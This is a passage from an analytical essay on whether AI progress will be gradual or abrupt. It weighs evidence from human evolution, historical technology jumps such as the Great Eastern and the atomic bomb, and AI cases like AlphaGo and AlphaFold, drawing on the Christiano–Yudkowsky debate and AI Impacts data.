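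When many lineages would benefit from the same ability, it does evolve repeatedly. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight independently, much as separate inventors developed the jet engine. So having a large number of lineages can matter in biology when many of them would benefit from the same ability.

The human jump may also have consisted of copying. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope writes that other animals pass on only genetic changes, and what each generation learns disappears when it dies, whereas humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Psychologists found a similar pattern when they compared apes with human infants. The apes were nearly as good at working memory and at understanding simple physical systems, but far worse at imitation and other cultural skills.

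If so, what set humans apart is that they began to copy each other, and progress sped up once they had accumulated enough to copy. AI developers already copy each other, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so neither would be gaining a new ability. Chimpanzees also pass on some knowledge, so the contrast is not perfectly sharp. According to one commenter, chimpanzees that grow up without this knowledge die in the wild.

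### Would people have found it sooner?

Christiano's main reply depends on the assumption that people would adopt a simple and powerful improvement sooner than evolution did. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined this assumption in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% probability that there are simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture. He gave a 30% probability that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and stressed how rough both figures were.

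Chimpanzees have good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and good social skills, such as reading emotions, but they lack cultural skills, meaning language, imitation and teaching. Ngo considered three reasons why no other species had developed cultural skills close to the human level, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

Ngo gave 40% to the idea that cultural skills are not much use until a species is close to the human level in other respects. One reason might be the accuracy of copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the number is about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. Small, steady gains in memory or social skill could therefore make culture suddenly much more valuable. A commenter objected that some skills are far easier to copy than others,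 so a species would become able to pass them on one after another, and total progress could still be smooth. Ngo agreed that the argument was not conclusive, but thought accuracy mattered more when some skills depend on others.

Ngo gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that cultural skills would have helped but selection did not directly reward them. Language is useless without a listener, speakers may lie, and listeners may not return the favour. But he noted that chimpanzees show some altruistic behaviour, which faces similar obstacles. He still found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

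The remaining 15% went to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for a species without strong general abilities. In that case, even developers who always aimed at usefulness could see some abilities appear rapidly once their systems had the prerequisites.

On the second question, Ngo doubted that people would do much better than evolution. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticizing an early type of network. Ngo also suspected that nobody would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from cultural learning without having seen it. And AI researchers leave most of the design of a neural network to an automatic training process they do not understand well. They may miss an important idea because their intuitions have little to do with what makes the network work. They may also be unable to specify the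 abilities they want and train instead on whatever is easiest to measure, in which case, like natural selection, they would aim at one thing and get another.

Ngo did see one reason to expect smooth progress. People can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so the system can be valuable even if it is bad at many parts of a job, whereas an animal has to be competent at everything it must do to survive. He found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and said writing the critique had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

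In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with the critique. He thought simple changes to apes had obviously existed, since that was how humans evolved, and that the important question was whether people would miss such changes. He also thought Ngo was wrong to compare how clever people and evolution are, because Christiano's argument was only about what each process selects for. Even if people were as bad at searching as evolution, Shah would still expect continuous progress if they judged their systems by usefulness. He compared the human case to a physics student who learns abstract algebra very quickly when he finally needs it. A graph of the student's algebra alone would show a sudden jump, but his progress in physics, which he was working on, would be steady.

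Ngo answered that culture eventually helps reproduction a great deal, so one can just as well say that evolution was selecting for fitness all along and did it badly. Shah asked whether a single monkey with a mutation that gave it a little culture would have more offspring. If not, evolution missed no available improvement, at least in reproductive success.

Another commenter noticed that Ngo's figures implied much more than a slight change of mind. If Christiano's argument needs a yes to both questions, the figures give it a 15% chance of being right and Yudkowsky's side 85%. Shah pointed out that a yes to the first question could favour Yudkowsky, because if a simple change turned apes into people, a simple change might do something similar to a neural network. The answer to the first question therefore settles little by itself. If no simple change existed, some abilities may emerge abruptly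 whatever people aim at. If one did exist, evolution went a very long time without making it, and the forecast depends on whether people would too. Ngo explained that he let the argument move him only a little because each further step had made him less sure he was still arguing about the right thing.

The comments also contain a thought experiment that separates the selection target from the number of searchers. Ngo imagined someone breeding monkeys and, in each generation, keeping those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than that of human ancestors, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt as that of human ancestors.

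This experiment has a single breeder with no rivals. If Shah is right, a lone search with a good target progresses smoothly, and the human case is no evidence that an industry progresses less smoothly when it loses developers. If Ngo is right, a good target is not enough, and more breeders would help only if some of them tried a route that the others dismissed. Competition could still matter indirectly, because customers who can go elsewhere give developers a strong reason to keep aiming at usefulness. A company without rivals would be freer to aim at something else, and its progress in usefulness might be as abrupt as it was for apes.

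## Historical jumps: ships, the atomic bomb and the first aeroplane

The history of technology is a fairer test of the claim than human evolution, because inventors, unlike apes, usually know what they are trying to improve. The largest collection of historical jumps is the AI Impacts survey of 38 trends.

### The ten largest jumps

The survey's researchers started with suspected jumps, which they found through their own knowledge, online searches and a bounty they offered for suggestions in 2015. For each one they chose one or more metrics, preferring those with good historical data. Once they had measured the jumps in years, Katja Grace, one of the survey's main authors, judged which ones were clear breaks from the trend.

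Of the 38 trends, 53% contained a jump of at least ten years, and 32% contained a clear break of more than a century. AI Impacts had previously verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and considered them rare. Even allowing for the survey's bias towards suspected jumps, Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't looking.

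These are the ten events that produced clear breaks of more than a century:

| Event | Metric | Jump in years | Developers and money, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | The Egyptian state |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | One promoter, Cyrus Field, who also put in his own money |
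| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 407 to 416 | One project |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | Field again, with a new company |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | The German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a load across the Atlantic | 351 | Many teams, competing for a newspaper's cash prize |
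| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | One project |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | Several national programmes; the American one cost $20–26 billion in 2014 dollars |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Soviet and American state programmes |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | A rush of research after a discovery in 1986 |

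The survey did not record how many developers were working on each metric or how much they spent. The last column relies on passing remarks and general history, and covers only trends that jumped. A proper test would need the same details for trends that stayed smooth, such as particle accelerator energy and transatlantic cable capacity. Grace listed as an open question whether jumps are rarer when more effort goes directly into improving a metric.

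The column does show that jumps can happen even when developers compete. At least four of the ten events had several competing teams or governments behind them. For the Atlantic flight, the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize, and many competitors prepared to fly once the First World War ended. John Alcock and Arthur Brown got across first, in a converted bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

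Atlantic crossing speeds jumped when aeroplanes gained enough range to cross the ocean, because sixteen years of improvements in their speed then counted all at once. The Wright brothers' first machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year one, in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976.

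Missiles crossed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engine stops. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier aircraft in the survey's Atlantic series, from 1945, flew at 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could make the crossing would be more than twenty times as fast. Grace points out that someone following the trends in rocket speed and range could have predicted this. Steady progress on the metric engineers are working on can therefore cause a sudden change in another metric that matters to everyone else.

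The survey also indirectly tests whether effort matters. The researchers sorted their metrics by how close each one came to the purpose of the work. They counted ship size as a "feature", something good to have but not the main point, and cotton ginned per person per day as a measure of product performance. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. The six measures of product performance averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps reached a century.

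Christiano's claim would predict this, since developers presumably work hardest on what their products are for. But six trends is a small sample, and 17 of the 73 jumps in product features come from two overlapping measures of the size of Royal Navy ships. Without those two trends, the average is still 4 jumps per trend. Performance also combines many features, so their jumps partly average out, as they do in a broad field.

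### Sempere's sample of 50 technologies

Estimating how common jumps are in general requires a sample of technologies chosen without looking for jumps. In 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably hadn't been thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the sample.

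He guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, clear break, which would be 4 technologies in 50, or roughly 10%. The big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. This average leaves out printing, whose jump came before 1750. He therefore estimated that a technology that will have a jump has about a 1% chance of one each year, and a technology in general about 0.1%. For AI he raised these estimates to a 30% chance of a large, clear jump at some point, and about 2% a year if it will have one. He said this adjustment was not principled.

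Sempere relied on his own impressions, mostly from Wikipedia articles, and suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. An AI Impacts researcher compared his list with theirs, which included eight of his fifty technologies. Sempere had marked seven of those eight as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three, though all three were large and clear.

The researcher also thought that broad categories, such as robotics, would be more likely to contain a jump than narrow ones, such as condoms. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of each. Medium jumps appeared in 29% of the broad categories and 10% of the narrow ones.

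Another reader argued that with enough archival work, someone can make almost any development look continuous, so it would be better to ask whether it came suddenly for the people who had to respond to it. Large ships may have developed gradually in Europe and still have come as a shock to the Aztecs.

Sempere replied that he hadn't been explaining jumps away, and gave radar as an example. Engineers built several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. He still counted radar as a jump because massive state funding for parallel projects made progress so fast, and because radar greatly reduced the effectiveness of German submarines. In that case, more money and more teams made progress more abrupt in calendar time, at least for the German navy.

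### The *Great Eastern*: one very large bet

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the ship displaced 32,160 tons and had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. The *Persia*, the largest ship launched three years earlier, was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it based the earlier trend on the Royal Navy's biggest battleships. Compared with that trend, the *Great Eastern* was a jump of about 400 years, or much less if the trend is modelled as a hyperbolic curve.

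The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on which dimension is measured. At 211 metres, she was a little less than twice as long as earlier ships. A ship 1.8 times as large in every dimension has about six times the volume, so the length and volume figures agree, but the jump looks much smaller in length. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere estimates the jump in length at about 40 years, because no ship exceeded her length until 1899.

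Some of the jump came from new technology. Wood had reached its limits for large ships, and the Royal Navy's longest wooden warships, at about 335 feet, strained under their own length. Iron hulls removed that limit, but other builders also had iron and made a much smaller step with it. AI Impacts measures the Navy's iron-hulled *Warrior*, launched in 1860, as a jump of 77 years in tonnage.

The difference was mostly ambition and money. A bigger ship needs more iron, bigger engines and more coal, so anyone who can raise enough capital can build a record-sized ship. The *Great Eastern* never earned enough to justify the investment. Her first American venture took in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected, while interest alone cost $5,000 a day. The owners never filled her holds and sold her in 1864. She then laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

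More shipbuilders would not necessarily have made this jump smaller, because the other companies had good financial reason not to build ships of that size. When liners grew again, they grew gradually. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the *City of Paris* of 1889 at 10,499 gross tons and the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* of 1897 at 14,349, both well below the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915.

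Sempere thinks that competition between liner companies prevented later jumps, and that Brunel shows what one person can do by ignoring economic incentives. If so, competition smoothed progress in ships partly by making companies careful with money. That effect could weaken if a few very rich owners entered the business for reasons other than profit, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

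Discussing Sempere's estimate, one reader argued that a jump caused by extra spending is quite different from a jump in technology, because an observer can predict it by asking who might spend that much. Another replied that several of AI Impacts' jumps came from sudden increases in spending. For people affected by a technology, the cause of a jump may matter less than how much warning they get. Shipbuilders could see the *Great Eastern* being built, but the atomic bomb was developed in secret.

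### The atomic bomb: a threshold in physics

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate if the trend was exponential, and more than 3,000 years if it was linear. If anything, these are underestimates, because the weight of the atomic bomb includes its casing and mechanism, while the figures for older explosives include only the explosive.

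A nuclear explosion requires a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape through the surface of the metal or are lost in other ways. The outcome depends on k, the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes.

At k = 0.9, one splitting leads to about ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the reaction dies out. At k = 0.99, it leads to about a hundred, still far too few to notice. Once k exceeds 1, the reaction grows until the material blows itself apart. At k = 2, one splitting leads to about 10^24 in the eightieth generation alone, enough to consume roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The eighty generations take about a millionth of a second.

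A larger lump of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because its volume grows faster than its surface. The smallest amount that can sustain the chain reaction is the critical mass, and half a critical mass produces no explosion. The American programme therefore made years of progress in enriching uranium and producing plutonium that would not have appeared on any graph of explosive power. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky made a similar point about the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago, noting that an almost critical pile had existed only an hour earlier.

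In the terms of the worked model, the discovery of nuclear weapons was lumpy. Grace (2015) argued in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them every year, they would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones.

One commenter disagreed because weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy. But even a weak bomb can be far more powerful per kilogram than TNT if it is very light. It is also unclear whether a weak bomb would have been any easier to build in 1945, when uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce.

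The threshold explains why there were no feeble early bombs, but it explains little of the 7,000-year jump. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that nobody knew fission was possible until 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if bombs had improved steadily over that period, they would have gained about a thousand years of normal progress every year. The main cause is that splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT, and almost nothing in nature falls in between. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reaches the same conclusion.

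Neglect does not explain the jump to the atomic bomb. Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan all had wartime nuclear projects, and Britain's merged with the American one. Estimates of the American cost range from 20 to 26 billion in 2014 dollars, about 90% of which went on factories and materials. Grace estimates the total at roughly 1% of one year's American output, spread over several years. Physicists came to believe in the bomb from about 1939, and governments began work almost at once, so it was not an improvement that had been left unpursued. Having many competitors can prevent unused improvements from accumulating, but it cannot make progress gradual when the physics allows only one large step.

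Whether the atomic bomb was a jump depends on the metric, however. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, against about $10,500 for TNT and $5,600 for ammonium nitrate. Including development, the average for the first nine bombs was about $111,000 per ton. So the bomb was at first no improvement in explosive power per dollar. By about 2013, the planned cost of new American weapons was about $400 per ton.

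Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, thought that progress might be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for ways to improve them. But explosive power per dollar leaves out the cost of delivery. One aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, while the equivalent amount of TNT would have needed a fleet. A general who counted aircraft and crews might well have seen an enormous jump in cost-effectiveness.

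Christiano thinks there are excellent specific reasons to treat nuclear weapons as an exception, and he doesn't think anyone has given comparable reasons for AI. In the published discussion with Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. He thought they could learn almost nothing about the bomb's power from the history of boats and buildings, and that even rough reasoning about the physics would help more.

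Rohin Shah would start from the historical record. If one technology in twenty had made an extreme jump, he would give the next one about a 5% chance, then raise that estimate if he learned that it used entirely new physics. He saw nothing similar in AI, which looked to him like existing systems on a larger scale. Bensinger's example was the human brain, which had already produced science. They disagree about whether general intelligence has a threshold like critical mass, and the number of companies working on AI doesn't affect the answer.

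### The Wright brothers and the boundary of a field

The Wright brothers paid for their experiments with profits from their bicycle shop. Their best-funded American rival, Samuel Langley, had a $50,000 grant from the War Department, but his machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. Compared with railways or shipping, almost nobody was spending money on aeroplanes. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, counts the Wrights as a big jump and describes them as more analytical and capable than any of their predecessors.

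The first aeroplane's jump is hard to measure in years of earlier progress, because nobody had made a controlled, powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1903, so there was no trend to compare it with. On metrics that already had a trend, the first aeroplane was unimpressive. It was slow, and its early flights covered only hundreds of feet, while balloons had been carrying people for more than a century.

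Christiano considers this the normal pattern. The machine had to become much better before it was useful, which also explains why so few people were working on it. Bensinger suggested that the Wrights may have discovered an important secret that others had missed, or that many people may have known roughly where the secret was and decided that it wouldn't make them rich. Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay that the Wrights' earlier prototypes had not flown under power at all, rather than flying 80% slower.

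The case also depends on where one draws the field's boundary. The Wrights confirm the claim if the field is heavier-than-air flight, but they are a counterexample if it is flight in general, including balloons and airships. One participant in the 2021 debate had a similar worry about AI, that a small group could invent some Technology X that leads abruptly to world-changing AI, and defenders of the claim would reply that AI was crowded but Technology X was not.

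In the worked model, the average wait for an improvement depends on the combined rate at which all developers are likely to find it, whatever their field is called. Suppose two aeroplane builders each have a 0.2 yearly rate of finding a workable design, and ten airship builders each have a rate of 0.01 because they seldom think about wings. The total is 0.5 a year, so the average wait is two years. Someone who treated all twelve as one field of flight and gave each a rate of 0.2 would get a total of 2.4 a year and expect an average wait of five months.

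This removes the dispute over definitions but makes the claim harder to apply, because before an improvement exists, nobody knows which developers are likely to find it. Even if the field is defined in advance by the goal customers are paying for, it can include many people with almost no chance of making the decisive discovery.

The participant also asked how small start-ups manage to beat large companies with every incentive to do the same thing. Another answered that one has to count the failures as well as the winners. If start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, the claim would have a serious flaw, but if they earned 10%, they would look like an ordinary risky investment.

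The first participant was not satisfied, because the average return can be normal even if a few projects succeed abruptly. Christiano himself answered that some start-ups do advance a technology rapidly and unpredictably, but that they account for a very small share of total progress.

### New approaches that start worse

Christiano's main reply to the boundary objection is that new methods in a big field start out worse than existing ones and attract investment early, so observers can see them catching up. He gave solar power, early cars, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

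He accepted that new approaches can still appear without warning, but thought that these surprises get smaller relative to the field as it grows. He also thought that some apparent jumps come from secrecy. If a company puts 20 person-years into a project before announcing it, outsiders see a jump where the company saw gradual progress.

The Atlantic crossing fits this reply quite well. Aeroplanes attracted a great deal of money during the First World War, while they were still useless for crossing an ocean, and their speed and range were public knowledge. This gave people warning, but the jump in crossing speed was still 351 years. The case supports the part of Christiano's claim that concerns predictability, but it is less reassuring about how quickly the world must adjust.

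Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, fit less well. Between 1911 and 1986, researchers raised the highest such temperature slowly, most recently by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. Many physicists took the accepted theory to mean that nothing could superconduct above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted close to that limit, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 26 years. The following year, another ceramic in the same family reached more than 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

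So the new approach already matched the old one when it appeared, and the warning lasted about a year. The larger jump came after the discovery had drawn attention to the new materials. In the model, developers can keep the backlog of possible improvements small only if they know where to look, so a surprising discovery can open up many improvements at once. The more people then rush in, the faster they make those improvements.

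Grace found that this pattern is common. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She had not checked this closely, but if it holds, a jump often begins a period of faster progress.

The participant who raised the boundary objection had expected something similar. A new idea often takes so much work to develop that its first version barely beats the old technology, but it can still change the slope of the trend. Progress is then smooth on most days, but extending the trend past the arrival of a new idea gives the wrong answer. The participant added that the gap between an idea and a working product is shorter in software, where existing systems handle many of the details. Christiano accepted that this was compatible with his own view, provided that new approaches usually start out behind.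 He thought AI could quite likely look fairly different within 20 years, but that such a change was unlikely within five.

### Do smooth fields attract more developers?

The same participant thought that smooth progress might attract developers, rather than many developers making progress smooth. People crowd into a field of small improvements because the work is profitable and doesn't require exceptional talent. The number of people now working on AI would then be evidence of the kind of improvements AI offers today, but only weak evidence that a big jump isn't coming.

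Suppose one field offers a hundred improvements worth a million dollars each, and another offers a single improvement worth a hundred million that takes ten years to reach. Small firms can make a living in the first field, but only a rich or stubborn developer will enter the second. The crowded field will therefore progress more smoothly. But if half its firms closed, each improvement would take longer to find and the backlog would grow, while the improvements themselves would still be small.

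Christiano's premises give him a partial answer. He thinks people gather wherever something is obviously valuable, whether or not improvements are easy, and then try many approaches. Evidence on races in structural biology supports the first claim, but the Atlantic telegraph does not fit it well. A working cable was plainly valuable. It cut the time for a short message from more than a week to minutes, and New York held a parade for it. Yet after the first cable failed in 1858, a second working cable took eight years, and Grace attributes most of that delay to a lack of support. Field led all five attempts and kept raising money when few others were interested, so he may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, though he would have made little difference to the size of the jump.

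With the atomic bomb, lumpiness affected spending directly. Grace compares the bomb to toothpaste sold only in large buckets. A person who needs toothpaste will buy the bucket, but would have bought a tube if there had been one. Governments might have started with modest programmes if nuclear weapons had come in small, cheap versions, but any government that wanted a bomb had to spend a great deal at once.

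Grace also thought the war had made the United States willing to pay extra for speed. The programme enriched uranium by several methods in parallel, which accounted for around half of its cost, and later programmes in other countries were much cheaper. So heavy spending accompanied a huge jump but did not cause its size.

Separating the two directions of cause would require an industry that developers left for reasons unrelated to the improvements still available. A merger forced by a banking crisis would be close to ideal. Rising development costs are a less useful reason, because they may mean that the easy improvements have run out and the remaining ones are larger and harder to reach.

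## Go, protein folding and Atari: small fields and one rich entrant

Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about cases from AI, which are better documented than steamships or early aeroplanes. These advances date from 2012 to 2021, and the people who made them had far smaller budgets than today's leading AI companies. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, made the advances in Go and protein folding, while small academic teams made those in image recognition and Atari games.

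### Go

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). For much of that time, few people worked on them. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) describes the early programs as the work of a few amateurs, joined from about 1990 by a growing number of full-time programmers. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly helped. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that do well. Programs could then use more processors to play out more games. Late in 2014, programmers began to add deep neural networks.

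DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports AlphaGo's Elo rating from a tournament against the best existing programs. A lead of 230 Elo points means winning about 79% of games.

| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
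|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 1 processor | 431 |
| Pachi | 16 processors | 1298 |
| Zen | 8 processors | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors, 8 graphics chips | 2890 |
| Fan Hui | | 2908 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips | 3140 |

The single-machine version won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. When it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap, it still won 77% of the games.

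AI Impacts did not include Go in its survey of jumps, but these ratings allow a rough estimate. GnuGo used the best methods from before tree search arrived in 2006. By 2015 Crazy Stone was about 1,500 points stronger, a gain of roughly 165 points a year. At that pace, the single-machine AlphaGo was almost six years ahead of Crazy Stone, and the larger version a little over seven. Progress had slowed in the last few years before AlphaGo, which would make the jump longer, but a new version of Zen with neural networks had just gained about one rank, which would make it shorter. Christiano estimated that the jump was "more like a few years".

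#### How much came from hardware

One researcher who studies AI progress argued in early 2016 that AlphaGo's hardware made the advance look larger than it was. AlphaGo was rated 2181 with one graphics chip and 3168 with 280, a difference about as large as the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo's single-machine version.

But most of that gain came from the second chip. With two graphics chips, AlphaGo was already rated 2738, about 800 points above Crazy Stone, and the next 278 chips added only 430 points. The neural networks mattered more than the extra chips. When DeepMind removed both networks, AlphaGo's tree search was rated only 1457, well below Crazy Stone. Adding the network that proposes likely moves raised the rating to 2416, and adding the one that estimates who is winning raised it to 2890.

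Hardware mattered more in training. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 graphics chips for about four weeks in total, which a company could easily afford and a lone programmer probably could not. The resulting network correctly predicted 57% of expert moves, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. Silver and colleagues found that small gains in this accuracy produced large gains in playing strength, so a moderate lead in predicting moves led to a very large lead in playing strength.

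The researcher also pointed out that the size of such a jump depends on timing. If DeepMind had waited another 10 or 20 years, the same algorithms on faster machines might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. In the worked model's terms, general progress in computing keeps adding possible improvements to every field that uses computers, and these pile up in neglected fields.

#### A broken trend or a bigger budget?

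About 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. One programmer did most of the work on Zen, and Facebook had one or two people on its Go program. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that the field was small, but they drew opposite conclusions from it.

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with very little new technology. Most of its parts, including the basic neural-network methods and Google's special chips, already existed. He used it against Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would already have a large effect, because earlier programs had most of AlphaGo's technology but were much weaker. Companies were spending billions on better software in general, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was building a Go program. Yudkowsky thought this was typical, and that advances very often happen where there is too little investment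 to guarantee that two groups will try the same thing.

Christiano thought this happens when the best program stops being the work of an individual programmer and becomes that of a large laboratory. He suggested plotting playing strength against research spending as well as time, and guessed that most reasonable curves would have given roughly the right answer for Go. He admitted that he didn't know the details of what had happened in board games. He did not expect this to happen close to world-changing AI, because by then people would be spending so much on all the relevant technology that only a shortage of skilled workers would hold them back.

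Both readings fit the ratings. Christiano's is more useful to a forecaster who knows the budgets, but outsiders didn't know how much effort DeepMind was putting into Go. A reader of Alexander's essay granted that AlphaGo's rating, if plotted within DeepMind over those four years, would probably have risen continuously, even though the advance looked sudden to outsiders.

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had expected a program's victory over a Go professional to be at least a decade away. In 2011, however, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the ratings of Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only slightly too early. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

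Progress in chess looks smoother. AI Impacts found that between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating on a Swedish list never jumped by the equivalent of ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. This is only weak evidence that chess's larger market made progress smoother, since AlphaGo's jump would probably have fallen short of ten years too. The Swedish list also tests programs on ordinary computers, so it leaves out IBM's Deep Blue, the closest thing in chess to a rich entrant.

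### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes have been measured but not yet published.

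The main score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the chain that a prediction places close to its correct position, averaged over four cutoffs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

DeepMind first entered in 2018, when 98 groups took part. Its system, AlphaFold, produced good structures for 24 of the 43 hardest protein segments, compared with 14 for the next best group. About a hundred groups took part again in 2020. By then several academic groups had methods as good as the first AlphaFold, but DeepMind had replaced it with a new design. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and 87 on the hardest proteins. Its typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best group's was 2.8. In the assessors' overall ranking, it earned 244 points and the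 runner-up earned 91.

On the hardest proteins, the best scores had shown no clear upward trend for a decade and stood at about 40 in 2016. DeepMind raised them to nearly 60 in 2018 and to 87 in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. These gains are hard to convert into years of progress because the result depends on which earlier trend is used for comparison. Both are enormous compared with the flat decade. AlphaFold 2 was less than a year ahead of the pace from 2016 to 2018, but that pace came from DeepMind's own 2018 result.

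#### Was a field of a hundred groups crowded?

Of the four fields, protein folding is the hardest to reconcile with the view that having many developers keeps progress smooth. It had about a hundred groups, a regular public contest and an obviously valuable goal, but a newcomer beat everyone by a wide margin twice in a row.

Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaFold 2 had shocked specialists who had already been shocked by the first version. He thought most of its ingredients were scattered across AI research, and that DeepMind's real secret was knowing how to combine so many of them in one complicated system. Christiano said in 2021 that he had no idea how large the field was or what AlphaFold 2 was good for, and guessed that its value was fairly small. He would be surprised by research worth far more than it cost, though even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case that people had picked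 out because it worked well.

Computing power doesn't explain much of the gap. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips, which was expensive for a university laboratory but not out of reach. The data was the most expensive ingredient to produce, but all hundred groups could use it for free because structural biologists had spent decades measuring proteins and putting the results in the public Protein Data Bank.

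How the work was organised probably mattered more. AlphaFold 2's main paper has more than 30 authors, who all worked on one system. A typical academic group had a few people on prediction, and its students needed publications of their own. Yudkowsky described machine translation similarly in 2021. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers were working on it worldwide, but that most were applying existing methods to another language or making a small change that beat the record by 1.2% to get a publication. If the protein groups were like that, their bets were far from independent. In the formula for the effective number of developers, a hundred groups with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent ones.

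Later work suggests that academics could have done much of this themselves. After DeepMind outlined its method in late 2020, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy by the following summer. The laboratory had the people and the equipment but had not known which design would work, so neither money nor the number of people fully explains DeepMind's success. DeepMind had a large team of engineers work on one ambitious design for years, and nobody else in the field had a comparable reason to take that risk.

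### Image recognition

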